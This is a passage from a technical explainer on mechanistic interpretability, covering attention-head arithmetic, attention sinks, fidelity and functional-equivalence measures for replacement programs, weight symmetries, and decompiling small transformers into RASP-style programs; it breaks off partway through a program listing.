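# Fidelity and functional equivalence of reverse-engineered attention components

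## What an attention head computes and what replacing one involves

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models, and attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one word of a text to another. Training sets a head's weights, which form a few large matrices with no explanation of what they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how such networks arrive at their outputs, therefore try to rewrite heads in a form that a person can read, such as a short Python function or a primitive (a simple named operation from a fixed library, like "attend to the previous token"). They then run this replacement in place of the original and measure how closely the two match. Fidelity is the general term for how close the match is, in whatever respect. Functional equivalence, which has several variants, is the stronger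 claim that the two compute the same outputs on a stated set of inputs, within a stated tolerance.

### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the computation in between as a sum. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, hundreds of numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running sum kept at each token position. In each layer, several attention heads read the stream in parallel, independently of one another, and add their results to it. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately, then reads the updated stream and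 adds its own result. Only the heads move information between positions. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

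Layer normalisation complicates the sum. Before a layer reads the vector at a position, normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues point out that every operation except the division is fixed and can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The division depends on the whole vector, so the effect of one component depends on what all the others have added. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) replace the division with a constant scale where the model tolerates it, because this makes a readable program much easier to extract.

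Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all positions. Perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. It is effectively the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among, so a model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4.

### One head on three tokens

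*Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, set out the attention formula, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the version for language models. Let *H* be the matrix with one row per token, each row holding what the head reads from the residual stream there. Three learned matrices turn *H* into queries, keys and values:

$$Q = HW_Q, \qquad K = HW_K, \qquad V = HW_V$$

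The attention pattern *A* and the output of the head are then

$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right), \qquad \text{output} = A\,V\,W_O$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of each query and key vector. *M* is the causal mask, which is minus infinity where a token would attend to a later one and zero elsewhere. Softmax is applied to each row separately, so each row of *A* sums to 1 and gives how much one token attends to itself and to each earlier token.

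Suppose a head with $d_k = 4$ processes the text "the cat sat". The query at "sat" is (2, 1, 0, 1), and the keys are (0, 0, 1, 0) at "the", (1, 1, 0, 1) at "cat" and (1, 0, 0, 0) at "sat". The dot products of the query with the three keys are 0, 4 and 2. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives scores of 0, 2 and 1, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245, so the head attends mostly to "cat" from "sat".

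Now suppose the values are (0, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) in the same order. The weighted mix for "sat" is 0.090 × (0, 1) + 0.665 × (2, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 2) = (1.33, 0.58). Last comes the output matrix $W_O$, which maps this short vector back to the length of the residual stream. Let the stream have three entries, and let $W_O$ turn any pair (*a*, *b*) into (*a*, *b*, *a* − *b*). The head then adds (1.33, 0.58, 0.75) to the residual stream at "sat". With a query of (0, 0, 2, 0) at "cat", the full calculation is:

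| Token that reads | Scaled scores | Weights on "the", "cat", "sat" | Mix of values | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (only itself) | 1, 0, 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| cat | 1, 0 | 0.731, 0.269, 0 | (0.54, 0.73) | (0.54, 0.73, −0.19) |
| sat | 0, 2, 1 | 0.090, 0.665, 0.245 | (1.33, 0.58) | (1.33, 0.58, 0.75) |

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ changes the pattern considerably. Without it, the weight of "sat" on "cat" would be 0.867. Dot products of longer vectors tend to be larger, and *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) suggests that large ones push softmax to where its gradients nearly vanish, which would stall training.

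### The QK part and the OV part

The formula has two parts. The query and key weights (the QK part) determine the attention pattern, or where the head reads. The value and output weights (the OV part) determine what the head passes on from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable: once a token reads from another with a given weight, what it receives depends only on the token it reads from. They trace some odd errors in one-layer models to this. A head that reads back to "keep" and raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" will also raise that of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because the OV part has no access to whether the current word is "in" or "at".

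In the toy head, flipping the sign of every entry in $W_O$ leaves the attention pattern in the table unchanged, but the head then adds (−1.33, −0.58, −0.75) at "sat", the negative of its original output.

In real heads, the unusual behavior may be in only the QK part or only the OV part. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examined induction heads in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, reads from the token that followed it, and predicts that the same token will follow again. One of these heads responded to rhyme. At the end of "gleam", it read from the line break after "dream" and raised the probability of another line break. Its OV part copied what it read, as in an ordinary induction head. Only its QK part differed, matching an "ee" sound instead of an identical token.

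Later projects use a method from a thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues. In it, the model runs once while every head's attention pattern is recorded, then runs again with the recorded patterns inserted. The OV parts apply these patterns as before. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, instead insert patterns that a Python program computes from the text. Their programs return only the pattern, *A*, so "replacing a head" here means replacing its QK part, while the OV part keeps its trained value and output weights.

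In another respect, the program replaces more than the QK part, because it starts from the text, whereas the original queries and keys come from a residual stream that earlier layers have already modified. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written information about Zambia, the subject of the passage, at the position of that "a". When they changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. A program that takes only the text as input would have to reconstruct this earlier processing.

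### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives most of a head's attention while often contributing little. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* and traced the effect to softmax. The weights in a row have to sum to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful, and the first token is visible from every later position. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B goes to the token that marks the start of the text.

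Attention to the sink adds little to the head's output because the value vector there is short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that it is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical value vector in the same head. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that works as an if-else statement. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to that token, which has the longest value vector. Otherwise, the head attends to the sink, which has the shortest.

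A large attention weight on a short value vector can contribute less to a head's output than a small weight on a long one. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on an attention sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and the other 0.1 on a token whose value vector has length 1. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.09, and the other token contributes one of length 0.10. A replacement that reads only from the sink places 90% of the weight correctly but loses the larger contribution.

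A head with an attention sink can be idle or active. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing single heads with strong sinks barely changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is consistent with those heads being idle. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of head behind the same striped pattern. In one kind, the value at the sink is close to zero and the head does nothing. In the other, the value has ordinary length and the head broadcasts one shared vector to every position. Their evidence comes from image models and toy tasks, so it is unknown how common the second kind is in language models.

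An attention sink matters even if all it does is absorb attention weight. When Xiao and colleagues limited Llama-2-13B to the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity was 5,158. It was 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, and 5.60 when they replaced those first four tokens with four line breaks.

### Four steps from head to verdict

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing the parts, and validating the descriptions. Projects that build replacements choose a component, describe it in readable form, and validate the description by running it in the component's place and comparing the results.

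An attention head may not be the right unit to explain, even though it is a natural unit for the hardware. One head that Luger and colleagues studied links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, joins the pieces of long words, and reads from one line break to the previous one, so any single short description of it will be partly wrong. Some projects, including that of Hayes and colleagues, reverse-engineer only a head's attention pattern, while Huang and colleagues reverse-engineer a whole small transformer, including its OV parts and MLPs.

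These two projects also differ in how they get a description. Hayes and colleagues record patterns on sample texts and ask a language model to write a program that reproduces them. Huang and colleagues translate the weights into a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, then remove the parts not needed for the behaviour.

We can illustrate the last two steps by returning to "the cat sat" and replacing the pattern with the primitive "attend to the previous token". At "sat", all the weight now falls on "cat", so the mix of values is (2, 0) and the head adds (2, 0, 2) instead of (1.33, 0.58, 0.75). To see how this affects behaviour, we assume that the stream at "sat" was (1, 0, 0) before the head acted, that no layers follow, and that the stream's three entries are the logits for "on", "down" and "still". The original head gives these words probabilities of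 0.725, 0.126 and 0.149, and the replacement gives 0.705, 0.035 and 0.259.

Is that a good match? The top prediction is the same. If the next word is in fact "on", the loss at this position rises only from 0.32 to 0.35. If it is "down", the loss goes from 2.07 to 3.35. Cross-entropy and perplexity compare the model with the text, so they register a change only in the probability of the word that happened to come next. KL divergence compares the two models with each other. For original probabilities *p* and new probabilities *q* it is

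$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and here it is about 0.10, mostly from "down". In a real model, each of the many later layers recomputes its own patterns from the altered stream, so the change may grow or fade before it reaches the logits. A substitution test runs the whole model with the replacement in place and measures the change that remains at the end. To be informative, the test also needs a comparison with ablation, which removes the head's contribution entirely.

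### Why the description should run

Sharkey and colleagues list what people hope to gain from understanding a network's internals. Three of these goals bear directly on readable heads: predicting what a model will do in untested situations, checking it for signs of dangerous reasoning, and changing its behaviour by editing the mechanism. In principle, a program suits all three, because one can run it on new inputs, read it line by line, or alter a line and run the model again.

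An attention head's pattern can predict a model's behavior even when the head does not produce that behavior. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules equally well, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring proper nesting. Attention patterns on familiar strings predicted which rule a model would follow on strings where the two disagree. But ablating the heads showed that some worked against the rule their patterns predicted, so the patterns would have misled anyone who relied on them to edit the rule.

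Writing a description as a runnable program is useful mainly because errors in prose are easy to miss. One head links the tokens of a year, and its attention patterns suggested that it covers every year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues then stepped through the years in a fixed prompt and found that the head responds strongly only up to 1986. Neither the patterns nor their breakdown of individual examples had revealed this limit. A program implementing the first description would have disagreed with the head on thirteen of the thousand years, and an automated comparison over all of them would have identified those thirteen. Luger and colleagues suggest that a second model can test a prose description by grading each example against it, but a mismatch may be the grader's mistake, and a vague enough description will pass anyway. Hayes and colleagues prefer programs because a prose description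 can't be substituted for the attention pattern to see whether the model still works.

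## What it can mean for two components to be functionally equivalent

Whether a model still works with a replacement inside it depends on which inputs count and how close the outputs have to be. Security researchers face the same choices when they study attackers who copy someone else's model by querying it. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish three goals for the copy. Functionally equivalent extraction aims to match the original's output on every possible input. Fidelity extraction aims for agreement on inputs from a chosen distribution, including those the original gets wrong. Task accuracy extraction aims only for right answers. Fidelity and accuracy conflict when the original makes mistakes, because a faithful copy repeats errors that an accurate one would correct.

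A program that replaces an attention head should be faithful to it, errors included, because a program that corrected the head's errors would describe it badly. Researchers usually can't show that the program and the head match on every possible input, so most claims of equivalence are weaker than that.

### Four claims of decreasing strength

Call the original *f* and the replacement *g*.

| Claim | Condition | What can still differ |
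|---|---|---|
| Same output on every input | *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every possible *x* | The weights and the internal steps |
| Same output on a stated set | *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) agree, exactly or within a tolerance, for every *x* in the set | Anything outside the set |
| Close on average | The average difference over a distribution stays within a tolerance | Rare inputs, possibly by a lot |
| Same task score | Both get the same share of answers right | Which answers each gets right |

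Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* discusses an example that separates the top two rows. A computer given 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 returns the same number, so the rule "return the input" matches it on all five inputs. But given 6, it returns 126, because it computes (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*. The product is zero when *n* is any whole number from 1 to 5.

With a tolerance ε and a measure *d* of the difference between two outputs, such as KL divergence, the worst-case claim over a set *S* is

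$$\max_{x \in S} \; d\big(f(x), g(x)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

and the average-case claim over a distribution *D* is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[d\big(f(x), g(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Mean KL divergence alone can't distinguish a replacement that fails badly on rare inputs from one that is slightly wrong on every input. Suppose one replacement is perfect on 999 inputs in every 1,000 and has a KL divergence of 10 on the remaining one. Its mean KL is (999 × 0 + 1 × 10) / 1,000 = 0.01. If the original was certain of a token on the bad input, the replacement gives that token a probability of about 1 in 22,000. A second replacement that turns a 50:50 choice into 57:43 on every input also has a mean KL of about 0.01, but its KL is no higher than that on any input.

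The mean does limit how common large errors can be. KL is never negative, so with a mean of 0.01, at most 1% of inputs can have a KL of 1 or more, and at most 0.1% can have a KL of 10 or more. But these limits apply to the true mean over the distribution, which researchers estimate from a sample. A random test set of 100 inputs would miss the one-in-1,000 fault about 90% of the time, and the measured KL would then be zero. The limits also hold only for that distribution. If the inputs that cause the fault made up a tenth of some other kind of text, the same replacement would have a mean KL of 1 on that text.

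Jagielski and colleagues measure fidelity by label agreement, the share of inputs on which both models make the same top prediction. A stricter version for sequences is match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the top predictions agree at every scored position. If the models agree at 99% of positions and the disagreements are independent, match accuracy is only about 82% for inputs with 20 scored positions. Neither measure can replace KL. For example, if the original gives two words probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a replacement that gives 0.99 and 0.01 makes the same top prediction, but the KL is 1.57. A replacement that gives 0.49 and 0.51 makes a different top prediction, but the KL is less than 0.001.

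Having the same task score is an even weaker form of equivalence. Two models that each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly can disagree on 200 of them if they fail on different questions. Even repeating the original training does not guarantee close agreement. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study that assumed full access to the training data and settings, in which the best copy reached a fidelity of 93.4%.

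Equivalence can be proved by checking every input if the input space is small enough. A vocabulary of 4 tokens allows 65,536 texts of length 8, but a vocabulary of 50,000 allows 2.5 billion texts of length 2, so exhaustive checks on a language model are feasible only for very short texts. Even with the weights of both networks, Jagielski and colleagues show that testing equivalence is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their proof uses two networks that differ only on inputs that solve a hard puzzle, picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total. With queries alone, a difference can be very hard to find, because a network nine units wide that reads three pixels, each with 256 possible values, can return zero on all but one of nearly 17 million inputs. These constructions are deliberately awkward, and equivalence may well be provable for a particular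 head, but a good score on a sample does not prove it.

### The same outputs and the same steps

All four claims concern outputs. When cognitive scientists began to model human thinking with computer programs, they also had to consider internal steps. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of *Computation and Cognition*, Pylyshyn (1984) calls two processes weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. The terms were already in use by 1974, when *Strong, Weak, and Functional Equivalence in Machine Simulation* appeared as part of a debate over a distinction that philosophers already credited to Jerry Fodor.

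Under Buller's formal definition, two procedures are strongly equivalent only if they give the same outputs and their intermediate states correspond one to one, with every transition between states preserved. Changing the end of the computer's formula from "+ *n*" to "+ (2*n* − *n*)" therefore makes a different procedure, though the outputs agree on every input.

Under this definition, procedures whose outputs differ at all can't be strongly equivalent, which is too strict for approximate replacements. A program can follow a head's steps but get slightly wrong numbers, and another program can match every output using different steps. It makes more sense to ask separately whether the steps agree, whichever of the four output claims holds, and to call that agreement mechanistic faithfulness.

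Pylyshyn's *What is Cognitive Science?* uses an imaginary example to show that a program may match a system's output perfectly yet reveal little about the steps that produce it. A box emits single and double pulses, and the double pulse always comes before the single one, except after a certain longer signal. A program could easily reproduce this pattern. But the box is transmitting English words in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "*i* before *e* except after *c*". It would disappear if the box transmitted French. Similarly, a program fitted to a head's attention patterns on English text may reproduce a regularity of English that has nothing to do with how the head works.

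What counts as a step is partly a choice. Pylyshyn argues that every description of an algorithm presupposes a set of primitive operations, and that two programs can be the same algorithm only relative to such a set. If "attend to the previous token" is one primitive, the replacement has no intermediate states to compare with the head's queries, keys and scores. If each dot product is a step, the replacement leaves out most of the steps. By Pylyshyn's rule, an operation with meaningful intermediate states inside it is not primitive. Finding such states shows that a description is too coarse, but failing to find them does not show that it is fine enough. Anyone who claims that a replacement uses the same mechanism therefore needs to specify the level at which the steps are supposed to match.

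Psychologists can rarely observe mental steps directly, so Pylyshyn suggested looking at how the effort a task takes grows with the size of its input. A computer that can fetch a table entry by name takes about the same number of steps however long the table is. For a simple machine that has to move along a tape, the steps increase with the square of the number of entries. Two processes whose steps grow differently can't be the same algorithm, but matching growth doesn't prove that they are. Buller describes a 1966 experiment of this kind in which Saul Sternberg showed people up to six digits, then asked whether a particular digit had been among them. People took longer to answer when the list was longer, but the digit's position made no difference, which suggests that they scanned the whole list even after finding the digit.

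Timing reveals little about attention heads, because a transformer does essentially the same arithmetic on every text of a given length. But researchers can read and change the intermediate vectors, which gives them much better evidence than Sternberg had.

### Different weights that compute the same function

Very different weights can compute exactly the same function, so comparing weights can't settle whether two components are functionally equivalent. For example, in a head where every token is a single number, suppose the query weight is 2 and the key weight is 3. When a token of value 1 reads from a token of value 5, the score is (2 × 1) × (3 × 5) = 30. With weights of −2 and −3, the score is (−2) × (−15) = 30 again. The score depends only on the product of the two weights, so the two heads produce the same scores on every input. Yet the cosine similarity of (2, 3) and (−2, −3), which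 is the cosine of the angle between them, is −1, the lowest possible value, because the vectors point in opposite directions.

Something similar happens with scores. Softmax turns the scores (0, 1) into weights of 0.269 and 0.731, and it turns (10, 11) into the same weights. Adding 10 to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The mean squared error between the two sets of scores, which is the average of the squared differences, is nevertheless 100. (Numbers can also be close while the functions differ.)

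In a full-sized head, an invertible matrix *U* takes the place of the sign flip. Multiply the query weights by *U*, and make the opposite change to the key weights:

$$(W_Q U)\,(W_K U^{-\top})^{\top} = W_Q\, U U^{-1}\, W_K^{\top} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$$

The queries and keys are now written in a different coordinate system, or basis, but their dot products are unchanged, and so is the attention pattern. The OV part has the same freedom with a second invertible matrix *B*:

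$$(W_V B)\,(B^{-1} W_O) = W_V W_O$$

In the toy head's example, "the cat sat", the mix of values at "sat" was (1.33, 0.58). Suppose we multiply the first entry of every value vector by 10 and divide the matching row of $W_O$ by 10. The mix becomes (13.3, 0.58), but the head still adds (1.33, 0.58, 0.75) to the residual stream.

For a head with queries and values of length 64, *U* and *B* each contain 4,096 freely adjustable numbers. The order of the heads in a layer is also arbitrary, since the model adds up their outputs, and 12 heads can be ordered in about 479 million ways. Comparing "head 3" of one model with "head 3" of another is meaningless until someone has matched the heads. Jagielski and colleagues point out that in other networks one can similarly reorder neurons or add dead ones without changing any output. An attacker who sees only inputs and outputs therefore can't recover the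 exact weights.

### When equal functions imply equivalent weights

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier theorem, which shows that attention has no other freedoms of this kind when it lacks position encodings, which give a model information about word order. If two such attention layers give the same output on every input, they have the same number of heads, and reordering the heads and changing bases as described above can turn either layer into the other.

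The theorem assumes that every weight matrix has full rank and that the product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ differs from head to head. The first assumption rules out dead heads, whose query and key weights could take any values without affecting the output. The second is needed because, if two heads always had the same attention pattern, one could move part of one head's OV matrix to the other without changing the sum of their outputs. Randomly chosen weights satisfy both assumptions with probability 1.

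Position encodings can change the result. The sinusoidal encoding of the original transformer adds a fixed vector to the input at each position. That leaves the inside of the attention layer alone, so exactly the same freedoms remain. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which many current language models use, instead rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position. The score between tokens at positions *m* and *n* becomes

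$$x_m\, W_Q\, R_{m-n}\, W_K^{\top}\, x_n^{\top}$$

where $R_{m-n}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between them. It sits between the query and key weights, so *U* and its inverse no longer cancel in general.

In a two-dimensional head, the query (1, 1) and key (1, 1) give a score of 2. If we double the first entry of every query and halve the first entry of every key, the vectors become (2, 1) and (0.5, 1), and the score is still 2. But if the distance between the tokens rotates the key by 90 degrees, the same rescaling changes the score. The original key becomes (−1, 1), which gives a score of 0, while the rescaled key becomes (−1, 0.5), which gives −1.5.

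Tran and colleagues prove that the only changes to the QK part that still preserve the head's function are those that rotate and scale each pair of coordinates as a unit. For a head of length 64, this cuts the QK freedom from 4,096 adjustable numbers to 64. The OV part can still be changed as freely as before, and the heads can still be reordered. Tran and colleagues again assume full rank and heads that differ from one another, and they also assume that the matrix between the two tokens in the formula is nonzero at every distance.

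The theorem covers exact equality on all sequences of real-valued vectors, the top row of the table. The heads in a trained model receive a much narrower range of vectors, on which more sets of weights may give the same output. For example, layer normalisation, before its learned scale and shift, produces vectors whose entries sum to zero. On two-entry vectors of that kind, (*a*, −*a*), key weights of (1, 0) and (0, −1) both give *a*. On the vector (1, 1), which this normalisation never produces, they give 1 and −1. The theorem also doesn't establish how similar the weights must be when two layers agree only approximately.

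Differences of basis account for much of the apparent distance between trained layers. Tran and colleagues took six-layer image and text classifiers, retrained the first attention layer from different random starting points, and tested weights along the straight line between pairs of the resulting layers. The loss often rises halfway between two good sets of weights, and this rise is called a barrier. Matching the order of the heads left 62 to 91% of the barrier, while also aligning the bases inside the heads left 7 to 12%. But when they retrained whole models on large datasets such as ImageNet and WikiText-103, they found no barrier-free path. Those models may differ in substance, or the alignment may have missed a symmetry, since nobody has worked out all the symmetries of a complete transformer.

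### A shared core in dissimilar transformers

If individual weights are arbitrary, one can look for properties that stay the same when a model is retrained. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three one-layer transformers from different random starts to predict a four-state Markov chain. This is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. All three transformers came close to the best possible accuracy, though the cosine similarity between their weights was near zero.

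Schiffman then searched each model's 64-dimensional hidden state for directions that both vary a lot across inputs and strongly affect the output. In each model, keeping only three such dimensions preserved accuracy, and removing them reduced it to chance, so he calls them a causal core. The cores lay at angles of 75 to 90 degrees to one another. But canonical correlation analysis, which finds the most strongly correlated linear combinations of two sets of measurements, gave correlations of about 0.99. When Schiffman fitted a linear rule for how each core changes from one token to the next, its eigenvalues closely matched those of the Markov chain. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a linear rule stretches or shrinks vectors along certain directions, and a change of basis does not alter them.

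This agreement is less surprising than it looks. A good predictor has to keep the four states apart, and four points, once centred, span at most three dimensions. An invertible linear map can turn any such arrangement into any other. So any network whose core mainly records the current state would show near-perfect correlations and the right eigenvalues, however it computes that state.

A second task, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 53, leaves more room for models to differ. Three two-layer transformers all learned to represent the addition as rotation around a circle, but they used different sets of rotation speeds. Whether they share an algorithm depends on the level of description, since "add by rotating" fits all three but a program listing the speeds would fit only one. During continued training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the cores grew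 from about 15 to 50 dimensions as the models added redundant copies of the calculation.

Schiffman also examined six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction in a late layer governed whether a verb was singular or plural. In one example, reversing it after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 among three GPT-2 models, and at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families.

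The result was less tidy on a harder task, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At the last token, Schiffman found a core of 7 to 21 dimensions that was sufficient for the task and could reverse the answer, but removing it left the behaviour largely intact. To find cores that were also necessary, he had to combine two token positions and use 16 to 143 dimensions in total. The method requires a precise question about one behaviour in advance, and he acknowledges that necessity, sufficiency and control do not fully explain a mechanism. A core is a set of directions at one or two places in a network, so two models could share a core but compute it with quite different attention heads.

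## Translating small trained transformers into readable programs

To compare what two models do head by head, researchers need a notation for the steps that heads and MLPs carry out. In *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav proposed RASP, a programming language for this purpose. Huang and colleagues translate trained models into a dialect of RASP.

### The operations of RASP

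Bau Lab's teaching page *RASP* describes the building blocks of the RASP language. A sequence operation is a variable with one value at each position, such as the tokens or their position numbers. A selector records which positions each position reads from. Elementwise instructions compute a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP does. To move information between positions, `select` builds a selector by comparing a value at the reading position with a value at each position it could read from, and `aggregate` averages the values at the selected positions. In *Tracr* (2023), Lindner, Kramár and colleagues equate a selector roughly with an attention pattern, and `select` and `aggregate` together with an attention head.

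This program reverses a string:

```
target   = length - indices - 1
flip     = select(indices, target, ==)
reversed = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For "cat", the indices are 0, 1 and 2, and the targets are 2, 1 and 0. Position 0 therefore reads from position 2, position 1 from itself, and position 2 from position 0, which gives "tac". (RASP originally modelled transformers without a causal mask, so a position may read from later ones.)

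A hand-written program shows one way a transformer could perform a task, but a trained transformer may do it differently. Weiss and colleagues compared their programs with the attention patterns of transformers trained on the same tasks. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the similarity varied, and for string reversal the patterns matched only partly.

Trained heads also spread their attention in graded amounts, which a yes-or-no selector can't express. In D-RASP, the dialect Huang and colleagues designed, `select` therefore returns a score for every pair of positions, and `aggregate` applies softmax to the scores before averaging. `element_wise_op` applies any function at each position, and `project` converts a variable into logits. Every program starts from the variables `token` and `pos`, which hold one-hot vectors. These are all zeros except for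 a 1 that marks the current token or position.

Huang and colleagues had a theoretical reason to look for short programs. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues conjectured that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones, an ability called length generalisation. If such models succeed because they run short programs internally, it should be possible to extract those programs.

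### An exact translation from the weights

Huang and colleagues' central theorem covers GPT-2-style transformers that still work when a constant scale replaces the division in every layer normalisation, which makes that step linear. It states that for any such transformer, some D-RASP program computes the same outputs on every input, and that this program can be calculated directly from the weights. The theorem is exact for the changed model, so its relevance to the original depends on how little the change affects the outputs. Huang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Baroni and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models to tolerate this change with little loss of performance.

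We can see how the translation works in a first-layer head. Let $t_i$ and $p_i$ be the one-hot vectors for the token and position at place *i*, and let *E* and *P* be the embedding tables for tokens and positions. The residual stream there is $x_i = t_i E + p_i P$. Writing *W* for $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, with the scaling and the normalisation constants folded in, the score splits into four terms:

$$x_i W x_j^{\top} = t_i (E W E^{\top}) t_j^{\top} + t_i (E W P^{\top}) p_j^{\top} + p_i (P W E^{\top}) t_j^{\top} + p_i (P W P^{\top}) p_j^{\top}$$

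Each bracket is a table, and the one-hot vectors pick out one entry. The entry of $EWE^{\top}$ in row "b", column "o" measures how strongly a "b" attends to an "o" based on the tokens alone, regardless of their positions. Each term becomes one `select` line. The tables use $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, so the arbitrary basis inside the head doesn't affect them. Their size depends on the number of tokens and positions, not on the width of the model.

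The head then averages the one-hot vectors themselves, with one `aggregate` line for tokens and one for positions. The token result lists how much attention each token in the alphabet received. The translation multiplies the OV part into the tables of any later component that uses this list. The same procedure works for every layer above.

The programs get long because each head makes a new, averaged copy of every variable it can read. A layer of four heads therefore turns the 2 initial variables into 10, and the MLP, once split into one piece per variable, doubles this to 20. Each further layer multiplies the number by 10, giving 200, 2,000 and 20,000. A head also needs a `select` line for every pair of variables it can read. In the fourth layer, four heads that can each read 2,000 variables need 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, such lines. By this count, a model with four heads per layer becomes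 a program of 56 lines if it has one layer and 16,201,616 lines if it has four.

### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues never write out the long program. They prune a coarse version and expand only what survives. The coarse version treats each head and MLP as a unit, with connections between them, and gives every connection a gate, a trainable number that sets the probability of keeping it. Where a gate closes, a constant vector replaces whatever the connection carried. The constant is the same for every input and every position, so no information gets through. Training adjusts the gates, these constants and the normalisation constants to minimise

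$$D_{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{pruned}) + \lambda \times (\text{expected number of open connections})$$

with the KL divergence averaged over inputs. A larger λ gives a shorter program that matches less well, so Huang and colleagues try many values.

They next expand the surviving connections into paths, such as "token, through the head in layer 1, to the head in layer 2", and prune again. In this step, they also try to split each MLP into single-input MLPs, newly fitted to reproduce the model's later outputs. Finally, they expand the attention scores into pairs of variables, as in the formula above, and drop the pairs that make no difference.

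The remaining program may still contain large tables of learned numbers and opaque MLPs. To replace an MLP, the pipeline records 20,000 of its inputs and outputs and applies each primitive in a library to the inputs. One primitive hardens a vector, turning (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) into (0, 1, 0). The pipeline then uses least squares to find the matrix that best maps the result onto the MLP's real output, and runs the model with this stand-in. If no primitive reaches 90% match accuracy, the MLP stays in the program, and a person has to work out its function from a chart of inputs and outputs.

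The library for tables includes the identity matrix ("read from positions with the same token"), a shifted identity ("read from the previous position") and all zeros ("read from all positions equally"). The pipeline tries them in a fixed order and accepts the first that keeps match accuracy above 95% of its value after pruning. It then trains the remaining tables towards zeros and whole numbers to make them easier to read.

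Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if at least one pruned program has a match accuracy of 90% or more on random inputs of up to 150 tokens, and they keep the shortest such program. They say they chose the threshold by common sense. It is much more demanding for tasks with long answers, where a single differing token fails the whole input, than for tasks with one-token answers.

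### The copying program, line by line

One of the tasks, Unique Copy, is to repeat a string in which no token occurs twice. The input consists of a start marker, the string and a separator, and the model has to write the string again, followed by an end marker. Huang and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers of one head each to do this. Written out from their description of each operation, the extracted program is as follows, where `q` stands for the position that reads and `k` for the one it reads from:

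```
1. s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k == q-1))
2. a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
3. s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k == q))    # separator seeks start
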